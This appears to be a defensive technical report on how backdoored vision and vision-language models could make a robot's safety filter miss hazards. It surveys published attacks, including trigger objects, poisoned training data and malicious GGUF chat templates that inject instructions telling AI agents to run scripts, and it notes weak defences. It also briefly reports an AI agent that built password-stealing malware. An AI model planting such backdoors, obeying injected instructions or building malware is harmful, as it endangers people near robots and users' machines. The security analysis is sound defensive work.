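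A moving robot has less than 16 seconds to collect points for a cell. It does so only while the cell is between 3 and 7 metres away, and at 0.35 metres per second it covers those 4 metres in about 11 seconds, enough for two or three answers. A cell that already has 60 unsafe points, perhaps from a time when the robot stood waiting in the corridor, would therefore stay unsafe through one approach with the trigger in view. The map gives much less protection on a first approach, because those two or three answers are the only evidence. If two out of three omit the sign, the map labels the buffer safe.

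The figure of 15 points per image is a simplification. A patch of floor fills about thirteen times as many pixels at 3 metres as at 7, so if the software counts every pixel, the last answer before the cut-off can outweigh all the others combined. A trigger that appears late would then matter more than it does at 15 points per image.

The count also slows recovery. If a cell collects 150 false safe points while the robot stands near the toolbox, and somebody then takes the toolbox away, the cell needs more than 150 unsafe points before it closes again. At 15 points per image, that takes eleven correct answers, or about 45 seconds.

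If the trigger is in view from the start, the failure occurs at the first answer, which gives the cell 15 safe points and no unsafe ones. The cell's estimated probability of being safe is then 1.

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds each newly found hazard to a failure set, the set of states to avoid, and never takes one out. A trigger that appears after the robot has found a hazard therefore cannot remove that hazard. The system also keeps areas it wrongly marks as hazardous. When the user asked the robot to avoid the "exercise station", it marked about four times the correct area. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues build their risk field from a single image taken before the arm moves, so the trigger has to be in view only for that image, and no later image can restore the missing hazard.

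### CORE's guarantee when detection fails on cue

CORE's probabilistic guarantee limits how often a missed hazard leads the robot into danger. The proof starts from a detection function m(r), the probability that one new observation reveals an unsafe region at distance r. It then follows the distance r from the robot to the nearest unsafe region that perception has not yet detected, by way of the quantity

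c / (r + ℓ)

where c and ℓ are positive constants. This is small when the nearest undetected hazard is far away, and it reaches its maximum, c/ℓ, when the robot drives into that hazard.

The designer accepts a total risk δ and sets aside a part of it, γ, for contexts in which the model cannot detect the hazard at all. The robot must take enough observations to keep the expected value of the quantity at or below (δ − γ)c/ℓ. The bound on the remaining risk then follows from Ville's inequality, a result from probability theory. If a non-negative random quantity has an expected value that does not rise over time, the probability that it ever reaches 1/a times its starting value is at most a. Here a is δ − γ, so the robot drives into an undetected hazard with probability at most δ − γ. Adding γ gives the total risk δ.

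To calibrate m(r), Ravichandran and colleagues lower Gemma 3 27B's 85% accuracy on unsafe predicates to 75%, a cautious estimate because the sample is small, and reduce it slightly as distance increases. At 0.35 metres per second and about 3 seconds per answer, the robot makes three observations while it covers 4 metres, though it would make only two at the measured 4.1 seconds. Using the adjusted accuracy and three observations, they certify that 90% of trajectories will be safe.

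The certificate depends on repeated observations. If each observation misses the hazard with probability 1 − m, and the misses are independent, then k observations all miss it with probability (1 − m)^k. The table compares the calibrated value with the values under a backdoor that succeeds 95% of the time and one that always succeeds.

| Chance that one observation reveals the hazard | All miss: 1 observation | 3 observations | 10 observations |
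|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 1.6% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a detection rate of zero, the last row stays at 100% however long the robot looks. In the derivation, the method cannot certify a risk below the chance of missing the hazard in every observation, so the best available certificate would allow a 100% risk. With a detection rate of 5%, the robot would need 45 independent observations to bring that chance below 10%, which would take about three minutes for 4 metres of corridor. Assuming independence also favours the robot, because if the toolbox is in one image, it is usually in the next. Ravichandran and colleagues recognise that a hazard which is hard to detect now is likely to be hard to detect a moment later, and they allow for this with the lower detection rate and with γ. They did not design either allowance for a correlation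 that somebody causes on purpose.

Another gap affects even an untampered model. The proof appears to treat a hazard as found once a single observation reveals it, whereas CORE's map takes a vote. At a 75% detection rate, at least one of three observations reveals the hazard 98% of the time, but at least two do so only 84% of the time. When the trigger is in view, the rare correct answer is outvoted and the buffer stays open.

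This leaves γ, which looks like the natural place to account for a backdoor, but the paper gives it inconsistent values. The main text assigns it a third of the accepted risk, while the calculation in the appendix sets it to zero, a choice described there as not conservative. The appendix also gives a cautious alternative, which assumes the model fails completely in 25% of contexts and works perfectly in the rest. That would certify only 75% of trajectories.

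Whatever its value, γ is a guess at how often difficult contexts turn up, so it has the same weakness as an average error rate. A third of the accepted 10% would cover a trigger that turns up by chance on one trip in thirty. If somebody leaves the toolbox by the sign every morning, the robot meets it on every trip, and no γ below 1 is large enough. The 93% success rate that Ravichandran and colleagues cite to confirm the certificate comes from 30 simulated runs with a model without a backdoor, so it doesn't apply to this case.

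### Why the failure raises no alarm

Llava 13B, another open-weight model that Ravichandran and colleagues tried, scored 0% on their 100 images because it wrote prose without the required predicates or structure. An integrator can make this failure harmless with a few lines of code that check the answer's format and stop the robot if it is wrong. An answer with no safe regions leaves the safe set empty, which is also easy to handle because standing still is always a valid command.

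An omission passes the same check. In the untampered run where Gemma 3 overlooked the wet floor sign, its answer had the right format and included a justification that ended, "AROUND is not needed as there are no hazards or social entities." A reader without the image would have found the whole answer plausible. A justification from a tampered model would be no better evidence, since the same weights produce both the justification and the predicates.

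The filter computes h from the map, so if the map has no buffer, h stays positive and the filter does not intervene while the robot drives over the wet floor. Santos and colleagues recorded how often their filter intervened in a simulated living room. The user wanted the robot to avoid a workout area with a floor mat and weights, which geometric mapping could not tell from free space. With geometry alone, the filter was active 0.0% of the time and the robot went through the area. When the language rule was added, the filter was active for 24% of the run and the robot stayed out. An engineer who took rare intervention as a sign of safety would therefore have preferred the run in which the robot entered the area.

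Someone who later finds the omission by comparing the log with the camera image will probably take it for an ordinary error, because current models make many. When Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared models using the same set of tools, the share of hazards missed ranged from 3.8% for GPT-6 to 60.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Average accuracy is a particularly poor measure of how well a model detects hazards, because most scenes are safe. Half the scenes that Tabbara and colleagues used were unsafe, so Qwen3-VL-8B, which never reported a failure, scored 50%, against 75.8% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. If only one scene in twenty were unsafe, the same detection rates would give Gemini 93.3% and Qwen 95%.

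## Experiments on models that fail only when a trigger is in view

The calculations for CORE used a backdoor success rate of 95% or 100% on triggered images. Researchers measure how well backdoors work in practice by tampering with a model and counting its failures. They have done this with segmentation networks, object detectors and vision-language models, the kinds of network that make up a constraint extractor. Most of these experiments used photographs of streets and homes and did not involve a robot.

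### Segmentation networks that label cars as road

*Poisoning the Pixels* reports the experiments closest to region relabelling. In an attack they call BadSeg, the researchers tampered with three networks that give every pixel of a street scene exactly one label, and tested them on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. The trigger was one or more faint circles or triangles added digitally to the image, and each tampered network had one hidden behaviour, such as labelling cars as road.

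The table shows the range of attack success rates across the three networks and how many points of clean performance each network lost compared with an untampered copy. Clean performance is scored from 0 to 100 and measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged over all classes.

| Hidden behaviour | Attack success rate | Points lost by ConvNeXt-T | Points lost by DeepLabV3 | Points lost by PSPNet |
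|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars labelled as road | 91–94% | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Cars labelled as people | 91–94% | 0.6 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Road labelled as cars | 96–98% | 0.6 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| Pavement labelled as road | 91–93% | 0.4 | 3.2 | 9.8 |

The researchers describe the tampered networks' clean scores as comparable to those of the originals. That is fair for ConvNeXt-T, but PSPNet lost 8 to 10 points in three of the four tests. An integrator could notice a loss that large by comparing the downloaded copy's score with the one the original developer published.

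The success rate also depended on where the trigger was. For cars labelled as road, it was 94% with the mark in the middle of the car, 89% with the mark elsewhere on the car and 70% with the mark beside it. The attack needed several marks to relabel a large surface such as a pavement. The success rate there was 93% with five marks and 49% with one.

The type of object mattered even more. The researchers tried to make eight kinds of object disappear into the road. Bicycles, buses, people and trucks did so at rates between 73% and 80%, riders and motorcycles at 41%, and trains at 1%. They attribute the result for trains to how rarely trains appear in the training images. Wet floor signs are also rare in most image collections, so a backdoor that hides them might be unreliable. Integrators can't count on this, because somebody who controls the whole training set can choose a different mix of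 images.

Some of the tampered networks failed only on particular cars. In one test, the mark made the network miss the car that carried it, with 91% success, while the network labelled the other cars correctly. In another, the mark worked only on red cars, with 90% to 92% success.

The researchers also attacked the Segment Anything Model, a predecessor of the SAM 3 network in CORE. It receives a point or a box and marks the object there with a mask, without naming it, so they attacked the mask's shape. On a set of laboratory photographs, the trigger made the mask vanish in 91% of cases. Other versions distorted the mask in 91% of cases or produced a mask where there was no object in 92%. A vanished mask in CORE would be a hazard omission, but CORE prompts SAM 3 with a word, and the experiment did not test word prompts.

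### Triggers elsewhere in the scene

An attacker cannot always put a mark on the object that is supposed to disappear. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) therefore placed the trigger, a Hello Kitty picture, elsewhere in the scene, such as on a wall. Their tampered networks labelled cars as road when the picture was present. For one network, the three versions of the attack at best caused 93% to 97% of car pixels to be labelled as road on images with the trigger, while performance on unedited images fell by about a point or less. An untampered network labelled only 0.13% of car pixels as road on the same test, so ordinary mistakes account for almost none of the effect.

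Distance made little difference to the strongest version, which succeeded 96% of the time when the picture was within 60 pixels of a car and 94% when it was 120 to 150 pixels away. The simplest version fell from 82% to 74% over the same distances. Lan and colleagues then printed the picture on a large sheet, filmed it outdoors and took 265 frames from the footage. Success dropped to between 60% and 64%. These frames are probably closer to what a robot's camera would see than the edited images are, although the test was small.

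Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *ConSeg*, used a motorbike as the trigger, which would not stand out in a street. They cut it out of one photograph and pasted it into others. Depending on the image collection, the tampered networks labelled riders as road, people as pavement or people as cats. Across six network designs and three collections, the attack's success rate ranged from 94% to nearly 100%. Other motorbikes, including some from a different collection, set off the backdoor just as well. It also worked with the motorbike on the road (89%) or against a building (96%).

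Both groups count pixels, so a success rate of 60% means that the network mislabelled 60% of the car's pixels. If a tampered network did the same to a pallet in CORE, the effect on the robot would depend on how the wrong pixels were spread out. If they were scattered evenly, each cell of the floor map would receive more safe points than unsafe ones, and the whole pallet would be marked safe. If they formed one solid patch, about 40% of the pallet would remain an obstacle, and the robot might still have to go round it.

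### Six defences against segmentation backdoors

*Poisoning the Pixels* adapts six existing defences to segmentation. The table gives the results for the network that labelled cars as road in 94% of cases before any defence.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the network further on clean images | Success fell to 53% with the largest set of clean images |
| Pruning | Removes the parts that respond least to clean images | Success stayed at 93% |
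| ABL | Looks for suspicious training images and retrains without them | Success fell to 78% |
| STRIP | Checks whether an answer is oddly stable when the image changes | Caught 9% of triggered images |
| TeCo | Checks how much damage to an image changes the answer | Caught 38% at its most sensitive setting |
| Beatrix | Looks for unusual patterns in the network's internal signals | Caught 1% or fewer |

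ABL needs the training images, which an integrator with a downloaded model usually lacks. STRIP, TeCo and Beatrix did little better than guessing. They were built for classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, whereas a segmentation backdoor may change only a small part of the output. Beatrix did better against the network that labelled pavement as road, catching 55% of the triggered images, presumably because pavement fills more of the picture.

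Fine-tuning is the most relevant defence for an integrator, who may already want to train a downloaded network on pictures of the building where the robot will work. It weakened the backdoor but left it working about half the time. In another experiment, Lan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean training images cut the success rate of the simplest version of their attack from 93% to 8%, but left another version at 55%. Abbasi and colleagues' motorbike trigger still worked more than 80% of the time after fine-tuning with 20% clean data. An integrator who does not know which kind of backdoor a network contains cannot tell how much fine-tuning has helped.

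### People who disappear from object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises, so it omits a hazard by failing to draw a box. In *Dangerous Cloak* (2022), Ma, Li and colleagues bought a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it for about 3.50 dollars and tampered with detectors so that they drew no box around the wearer. They tested three detectors on 17 videos filmed in six kinds of setting, including a corridor, the entrance to an underground car park and a basketball court with more than ten people. On average, the detectors missed the wearer in 90.5% to 100% of frames, depending on the setting. They also missed the wearer in every frame of two more videos, filmed in a canteen where the other people did not know about the experiment.

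Earlier attacks on untampered detectors used computed patterns printed on T-shirts and cardboard, with success rates between 17% and 64%. They used different videos, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that tampering with the model makes a physical attack more reliable.

The tampered detectors passed ordinary tests. On clean images, two had almost the same overall score as before, and the third scored about a point higher. Even the score for detecting people changed by less than a point. Scoring each class separately might have exposed one of Gu and colleagues' tampered traffic-sign networks, but it would not have exposed these detectors, because the standard test images presumably showed nobody in the blue bear T-shirt.

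The trigger was also specific. The same T-shirt in another colour had no effect, and when the wearer turned round, hiding the bear, the detector detected them again. Ma and colleagues say that distance and lighting mattered most, because the camera had to capture the bear clearly.

A fourth detector, Faster R-CNN, mostly resisted the attack when the researchers could tamper only with the training images, with success rates usually below 5%. When they also controlled the training process, as the publisher of a model does, the average success rate reached up to 94%. The T-shirt still worked in 78% of frames on average after a tampered detector was trained further for another task, as a user might do after downloading it.

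Robots see objects from changing distances and angles, so a trigger that works in only one position is of little use against them. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how a trigger's position and size affect a backdoor in a newer type of detector that uses a transformer. They first made a backdoor with a small patch that always appeared in the top-left corner of the training images. When they moved the patch to 144 different positions, the attack's success rate averaged about 4%. Changing the patch's size also weakened the attack.

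Their own attack uses an ordinary mug as the trigger and is designed to work at any size, position and viewing angle. They report 36.62% better attack effectiveness than earlier attacks under the default strategy and a 70.81% improvement across positions, with no harm to performance on clean inputs. These figures are improvements over earlier attacks, not success rates. A backdoor like this would be more dangerous to a moving robot, but a tester could also set it off more easily because the mug would not have to be in a particular place.

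### Vision-language models that misname or misplace things

Vision-language models answer in free text, so they can fail in more ways than a detector can. *BackdoorVLM* sorts backdoors in these models into five categories. The last column of the table is inferred from how CORE works, since the benchmark did not test robots.

| Category | What the model does when the trigger is present | Likely effect in CORE |
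|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | Refuses to answer | A format check could stop the robot |
| Malicious injection | Adds the attacker's text to a normal answer | None if the software ignores it; relabelling if it adds a safe region |
| Jailbreak | Follows harmful requests | Little, because the integrator writes the prompt |
| Concept substitution | Calls one thing by another thing's name | Hazard omission |
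| Perceptual hijack | Describes a picture that the attacker chose | Every hazard goes missing if that picture shows an empty corridor |

The benchmark used two open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. With about 1% of the training examples tampered with, a trigger phrase in the text worked at least 97% of the time in four of the five categories and 18% to 78% of the time in the fifth, concept substitution. Image triggers were much less stable. A small patch worked 0% to 37% of the time, while patterns that covered the whole image did better, sometimes reaching nearly 100%. When a trigger had both a text part and an image part, the models relied on the text, and the image part alone worked at most 11% of the time.

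This is mildly good news for CORE. Its prompt is fixed, so the image results are the relevant ones, and concept substitution, the category closest to hazard omission, was especially unreliable. With the patch as trigger, LLaVA used the wrong name in 17.1% of triggered cases but also in 11.2% of trigger-free ones. An integrator might well reject that model for inaccuracy alone.

But the weakness depends on how the attacker trained the model. When the share of tampered examples rose to 5%, the patch worked 60% to 99% of the time on LLaVA, depending on the category, and concept substitution reached 65%. A third party that publishes its own retrained model can set that share as high as it likes. In these tests, the backdoored LLaVA scored 75.2 on questions about images, against 76.7 for the original model, so there was little sign of the backdoor in its clean performance.

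Other experiments attack grounding, the ability of some vision-language models to answer a request such as "find the French fries" with the coordinates of a box. In *IAG*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) made such models return the box of a different object in the picture. They counted an attack as successful when the returned box overlapped the attacker's chosen object by more than half. Across three models and five sets of images, the attack succeeded 26% to 68% of the time, and clean performance fell by less than three points. If a constraint extractor made this mistake with a wet floor sign, it might put the buffer around a potted plant.

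The trigger in this attack is a nearly invisible pattern over the whole image, which the attacker computes separately for each image. That suits an attack on software that reads web pages, since the attacker can supply the images. For a robot whose camera feeds its own computer, the attacker would need access to the video before the model sees it, and could then paint out the sign without needing the backdoor. The results on defences are more useful for robots. Rounding the model's parameters to 8 bits only lowered the attack's success rate from 66.9% to 66.2%, so an integrator should not expect compression to remove a backdoor. CORE's Gemma 3 runs at 4 bits, which Li and colleagues did not test.

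### A knife and a vase as triggers for robot agents

Unlike the experiments described so far, which measure what a model outputs, *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) measured what an agent then does. Its agents are vision-language models that look at a simulated home through a camera and choose each step from a list of actions, such as picking up an object. In one simulator, the trigger was a kitchen knife, and the hidden behaviour was to pick it up and put it on the sofa. In the other, the hidden behaviour was to pick up a vase and drop it on the floor. Each test used 100 scenes with the trigger and 100 without it.

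| Model and simulator | Attack success rate | False triggering rate | False triggering rate without the extra training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B, knife | 77.9% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, vase | 59.2% | 0% | 22.5% |
| InternVL3 8B, knife | 74.1% | 0% | 50.0% |
| InternVL3 8B, vase | 80.8% | 0% | 81.3% |

The last column shows results when the researchers left out a training stage that compares pairs of scenes with and without the trigger. One agent then began the hidden behaviour in 81% of scenes with no vase, which any user would have noticed. With the stage included, there were no false triggers, but each test had only 100 trigger-free scenes, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A small acceptance test would probably miss a rate that low.

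The tampered agents also did slightly better on their ordinary tasks than agents trained only on those tasks, but their success rates were still only between 18% and 34%. A user whose agent fails most of its ordinary tasks has little reason to be suspicious when it does something odd.

Zhan and colleagues also put knives in unlikely places, such as bathrooms, gardens and supermarkets. The hidden behaviour started in 92.3% of these cases, whereas the table counts only cases in which the agent finished the job. In the simulator with the vase, most failures happened because the backdoor did not start. This happened when the vase was small or partly hidden, or when the agent had to put something else down first. In the simulator with the knife, the agent often recognised the trigger but then failed to navigate or grasp correctly.

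The false triggering rate comes from the agent's written reasoning, where a triggered agent would mention seeing a knife and satisfying a "KNIFE law". Anybody who read the log would have seen that something was wrong. But a backdoor does not need to show up in the text, and the tampered detectors and segmentation networks output no reasoning.

The researchers also backdoored GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which did not support the extra training stage for images. The attack's success rate was 32% with the knife as the trigger and 56% with the vase, and the false triggering rates were 10% and 20%. A robot that uses a hosted model may also be at risk if a third party has fine-tuned it.

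### Common triggers and rare ones

The choice of trigger involves a trade-off between how often the backdoor activates and how easily people notice it. A household robot with the knife backdoor would misbehave in almost every kitchen, and its owner would probably return it within a day. If the trigger were a blue T-shirt with a particular bear on it, the robot might work for years without a failure, but the backdoor would seldom activate unless somebody brought the shirt.

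The earlier green toolbox example illustrates this with rough numbers. The model's miss rate is 15% without the trigger and 95% with it. The integrator tests the model on 1,000 images of hazards from ordinary use.

| Share of hazard scenes that contain the trigger object | Fall in the measured score | Chance that at least one test image contains it | Hazards passed, on average, before the object appears by chance |
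|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | almost 100% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.8 points | almost 100% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 points | 63% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.008 points | 10% | 10,000 |

With 1,000 images, chance can move the score by about two points either way. The integrator would probably notice the backdoor in the first row from the score. In the second row the score looks normal, but about ten of the test images contain the object, and nine or ten of those fail. An engineer who looked through the 160 or so failures might notice that the same object kept turning up. In the third row, one extra failure among 150 would not reveal the backdoor.

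The motorbike trigger shows how a common object might reveal a backdoor. One version made the network label riders as road, and riders are often near motorbikes. If any motorbike sets off the backdoor, ordinary street scenes should too, and the network should be bad at recognising riders in clean tests. Abbasi and colleagues report clean performance as averages over all classes and all pixels, which would hide most of the damage. With 19 classes, a drop from 50 to zero on riders would lower the class average by only 2.6 points.

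The last column of the table does not limit an attacker who can bring the object along. The attacker still has to get it past the people who work in the building, and it has to appear large and clear enough in the camera's view, as the results with the small vase and the distant T-shirt show. An odd object is also more likely to attract attention. When Abbasi and colleagues asked three chatbots to look for signs of a backdoor in tampered training images, the chatbots flagged 60% to 100% of those with the Hello Kitty picture and none of those with the motorbike.

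A trigger can also be a rare combination of common things. The detectors of Ma and colleagues failed only when a blue T-shirt and a cartoon bear appeared together. The red car with a mark on it is similar. Zhan and colleagues mention that a trigger could be two objects seen together, a spatial relationship or an event such as an apple falling, but they did not test these and expect them to be harder to make reliable. Combinations make an integrator's search for triggers much longer. A list of 200 objects that might turn up in a hospital contains 19,900 pairs, without counting colours or positions.

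### What carries over to a constraint extractor

The evidence is strongest for the segmentation step. Tampered networks have omitted objects and mislabelled surfaces, and at least one version of Segment Anything is vulnerable. Relabelling may be harder in CORE than in the street scenes, though, because both the floor mask and the pallet's mask would have to be wrong. None of these experiments tried to corrupt two separate outputs at once. The 49% success rate for pavement with a single mark suggests that one small object might not be enough to get a whole lawn labelled as a path.

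The evidence for the vision-language model is less direct. In these experiments, it refused to answer, added text, used a wrong name, pointed to the wrong object or started an unwanted task. No experiment made it drop one hazard from a structured list and leave the rest correct. Such an omission may well be easier to cause than the other behaviours, since Gemma 3 left out the wet floor sign without any tampering. Still, the success rates for image triggers in other tasks are only a rough guide to how reliably a trigger would cause it.

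Most of these success rates are also for single images, while CORE combines several. If three equally weighted answers cover the floor beside the sign, two omissions are enough to open the buffer.

| Chance that one answer omits the sign | Chance that the map opens the buffer |
|---|---|
| 15% (ordinary error) | 6% |
| 35% | 28% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 99% |

Combining answers by majority vote helps against ordinary errors and helps a little against a weak backdoor. Once the backdoor works more than half the time, voting makes the backdoor more reliable. The T-shirt videos also give direct evidence that real misses are not independent. In most of them, the detector missed the wearer in every frame for around ten seconds.

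None of these papers tests a moving robot whose safety filter gets its constraints from a tampered model. Zhan and colleagues come closest, but their agents work in simulated homes, choose high-level actions and have no filter. So these papers don't measure how often a robot with a tampered constraint extractor would enter a closed aisle or a wet corridor. A direct test would repeat CORE's 30 unsafe trials with a tampered copy of Gemma 3 or SAM 3, once with the trigger in view and once without.

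## How a tampered model can reach a robot, and what provenance proves

In all of these experiments, the researchers themselves tampered with the models. An attacker targeting someone else's robot would have to tamper with the model before the integrator installs it. The obvious place to try is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish or download models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reports more than 3 million models and 18 million users there.

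Many of these models are altered copies of others. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models and traced family trees linking fine-tuned copies to their parents. Whoever makes each new copy can change its weights, and the copy that best suits a robot may be several generations removed from the developer whose name it bears.

### Where a model can change on its way

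| Point of change | Who could act there | What the integrator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose web pages or pictures the developer collects | The developer's genuine release |
| Shared vision encoder | Whoever trained or republished the encoder | A model from another developer, which may or may not name the encoder |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Any contributor to the dataset | A model that does its ordinary task |
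| Small adapter | Whoever publishes the adapter | An untouched base model and a small extra file |
| Converted or compressed copy | Whoever converts it | A familiar model name under an unfamiliar account |
| Code shipped beside the weights | Whoever uploads the files | Python files, or a request for permission to run them |
| Look-alike account | Anybody | A near-copy of a real developer's page |

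Tampering is hardest to notice when it happens before training ends, because the developer then publishes the altered model in good faith. This can happen through the vision encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns an image into numbers for the language part. Developers often use a ready-made encoder. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions LLaVA-1.6, whose encoder has about 428 million parameters, while the layers connecting it to the language model have about 70 million. Developers usually freeze the encoder and train the rest, so an attacker with the finished model will find the connecting layers easier to change. But if somebody had tampered with the encoder before it was frozen, its weights would pass unchanged into every model built on it. Whether a backdoor still worked there would depend on how the new layers processed the encoder's output.

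Wang and colleagues found that an attacker can change a backdoor's trigger after the model is published. They start with a model whose backdoor is triggered by a word, then compute a change to an image that sets off the same behaviour without the word. They call this infection, though the backdoor spreads only from text to images within one model. On the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the method raised the attack success rate by up to 330%. A fixed prompt therefore protects a system like CORE less well than it seemed to, because the integrator can't control what the camera sees. The attacker needs the model's parameters and the original trigger, and the publisher of a tampered model has both. Still, a computed pattern that works in an image file may fail when it is printed and shown to a moving robot.

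An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. Adapters are popular because they can be shared without publishing the whole model again. An integrator who compares the base model with the developer's release will find that they match, but this check doesn't cover the adapter.

Converted copies are hard to avoid when a model has to fit on a robot's computer. CORE runs Gemma 3 27B at 4 bits, and if the developer offers no such version, the integrator has to make one or use one made by a third party. Many of the copies on Hugging Face use GGUF, a file format for running models locally. Besides the weights, a GGUF file holds a chat template, a small program that turns each conversation into the text the model reads. A template can add instructions the user never sees. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* explains that an attacker can make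 the model's page display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one, so checking the page is not enough. A constraint extractor's template deserves the same review as its prompt. An integrator can remove this route by downloading the original model and converting it in-house.

### Poisoned recordings for a robot arm

Hobbyists and laboratories share recordings of their robots through LeRobot, a software library for low-cost robot arms. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) cites a count of 481 community datasets with 22,900 episodes, or recorded performances of a task. People use such recordings to train vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output the arm's movements. In a robot with a safety filter, SmolVLA, a small model of this kind, would supply the commands rather than the safe set. But an integrator might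 well fine-tune a constraint extractor on shared images in the same way.

Bühler and Schutera tested how many poisoned episodes it takes to give smolVLA a backdoor. They recorded their own data instead of using community data, collecting 400 episodes of an arm putting a blue Lego brick on a black square. They trained three models on 320 of these episodes, adding zero, one or three poisoned episodes. In the poisoned episodes, the instruction began with the word "!Imperio" and the arm went to a fixed position instead of doing the task. Each model then attempted the task 30 times without the word and 90 times with it.

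| Poisoned episodes among 320 clean ones | Task success without the word | Task success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, about 1% of the training set, the arm locked into the fixed position whenever the word appeared anywhere in the sentence. With one poisoned episode, the arm still moved in roughly the right way but seldom finished the task. The first row shows that the word alone confused even the untampered model, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the fall from 50%. The claim that ordinary performance did not suffer is also less certain than it sounds, because a ten-point loss could easily go unnoticed in 30 attempts.

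Bühler and Schutera calculate that an attack matching the 1% share across LeRobot's community data would need about 230 episodes, or about five average datasets. They leave open whether the effect would hold at that scale. Fewer episodes might be enough, since a study of language models that they cite found that about 250 poisoned samples were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, whatever the size of the training set. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) uses larger shares on smolVLA, with poisoned examples making up 20% of the training data for most of the attacks and 2% for two earlier ones. The researchers chose those shares as settings, not as minimums, so the smallest amount that would work is still unknown.

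A short script could have flagged the poisoned episodes in this experiment, because the camera picture stayed frozen for 15 seconds and the instruction began with a word unrelated to the task. Poisoned photographs in which a sign goes unlabelled whenever a toolbox stands next to it would be harder to spot, since careless labelling also leaves signs unlabelled. Further training on clean data may not help much more with robot models than it did with the segmentation networks, since *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) concerns backdoors in these models that persist through such training.

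### Malicious models on Hugging Face in 2026

Attackers already use model hubs, though mostly for ordinary computer crime. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository, the folder in which a model's files are published, that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the fake repository copied the real model's description almost word for word and added a script that downloaded password-stealing software. It was among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face at the time, with over 200,000 downloads, though the attacker may have inflated that number.

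The fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 models worked in a similar way. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. The most popular, with 28,412 downloads, contained no neural network, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The script ran if the user had switched on `trust_remote_code`, a setting that allows Python code supplied with a model to run. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code would do. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, another 19 repositories appeared within days.

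Leaving that setting off is sensible, but for a time it was not enough. In June, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's software for loading models, that let an attacker's configuration file run code even when the user had forbidden it (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*, 2026).

On 24 November a Hugging Face account published a program for stealing passwords and access keys, disguised as a retrained Llama model. The security company JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built it. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises JFrog's findings, the program first ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's secrets to the internet. The account then changed its name and published a second model, which had no weights and set off no warning. Hugging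 Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims.

Two days later, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* reports five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. Two contained a Windows remote-control program, stored after the end of the weights, where model-running software never reads. Their chat templates instructed the model to begin each answer with a command that would unpack and start the program. The other three had templates that inserted a false system instruction when certain phrases appeared, telling any AI agent with access to the computer to download and run a script.

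Five in more than three million is reassuring only for the kind of attack that Düzgün looked for. All five were GGUF files, and Hugging Face holds 226,310 GGUF repositories (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*), so the rate among them is about one in 45,000. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million models and raised about 352,000 warnings about 51,700 of them, but a warning about suspicious code does not confirm an attack.

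An integrator should take this malware seriously, because code running on a robot's computer can alter the map, the safe set or the filter without a backdoor in the model. Scanning for it takes little effort, but the scans examine files without running the model, so they cannot show whether the model omits a wet floor sign when a toolbox is in view.

### Whether anyone has found a backdoor in a model in real use

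News reports often call malware of this kind a backdoor, meaning a way into the computer. The three models with phrase-activated templates come closest to the narrower sense of a hidden behaviour with a trigger. They meet the definition if f is the whole downloaded file, including the template, but not if f is only the weights, since nobody had to alter any parameters. One trigger phrase was "What is", which is so common that almost any test conversation would have set it off.

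None of the investigators reported a hidden behaviour trained into a model's weights, but they were not testing for one, so this is only weak evidence that the site hosts no such models. Strangers do retrain models to behave differently and republish them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models in July whose publishers had removed the safety limits and openly said so. If one of these publishers had also trained a model to ignore a particular sign, a malware scanner would not have detected it.

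It may also be that few attackers have had a reason to try. Pluto Security estimates that the Qwen2 impostor earned about $5,000 from cryptocurrency, and stolen passwords can be sold. Someone who hides a sign from a cleaning robot gains nothing unless they want to harm a particular building or company. This is somewhat reassuring for an integrator who supplies a small warehouse, but less so for one who supplies a port or a military base.

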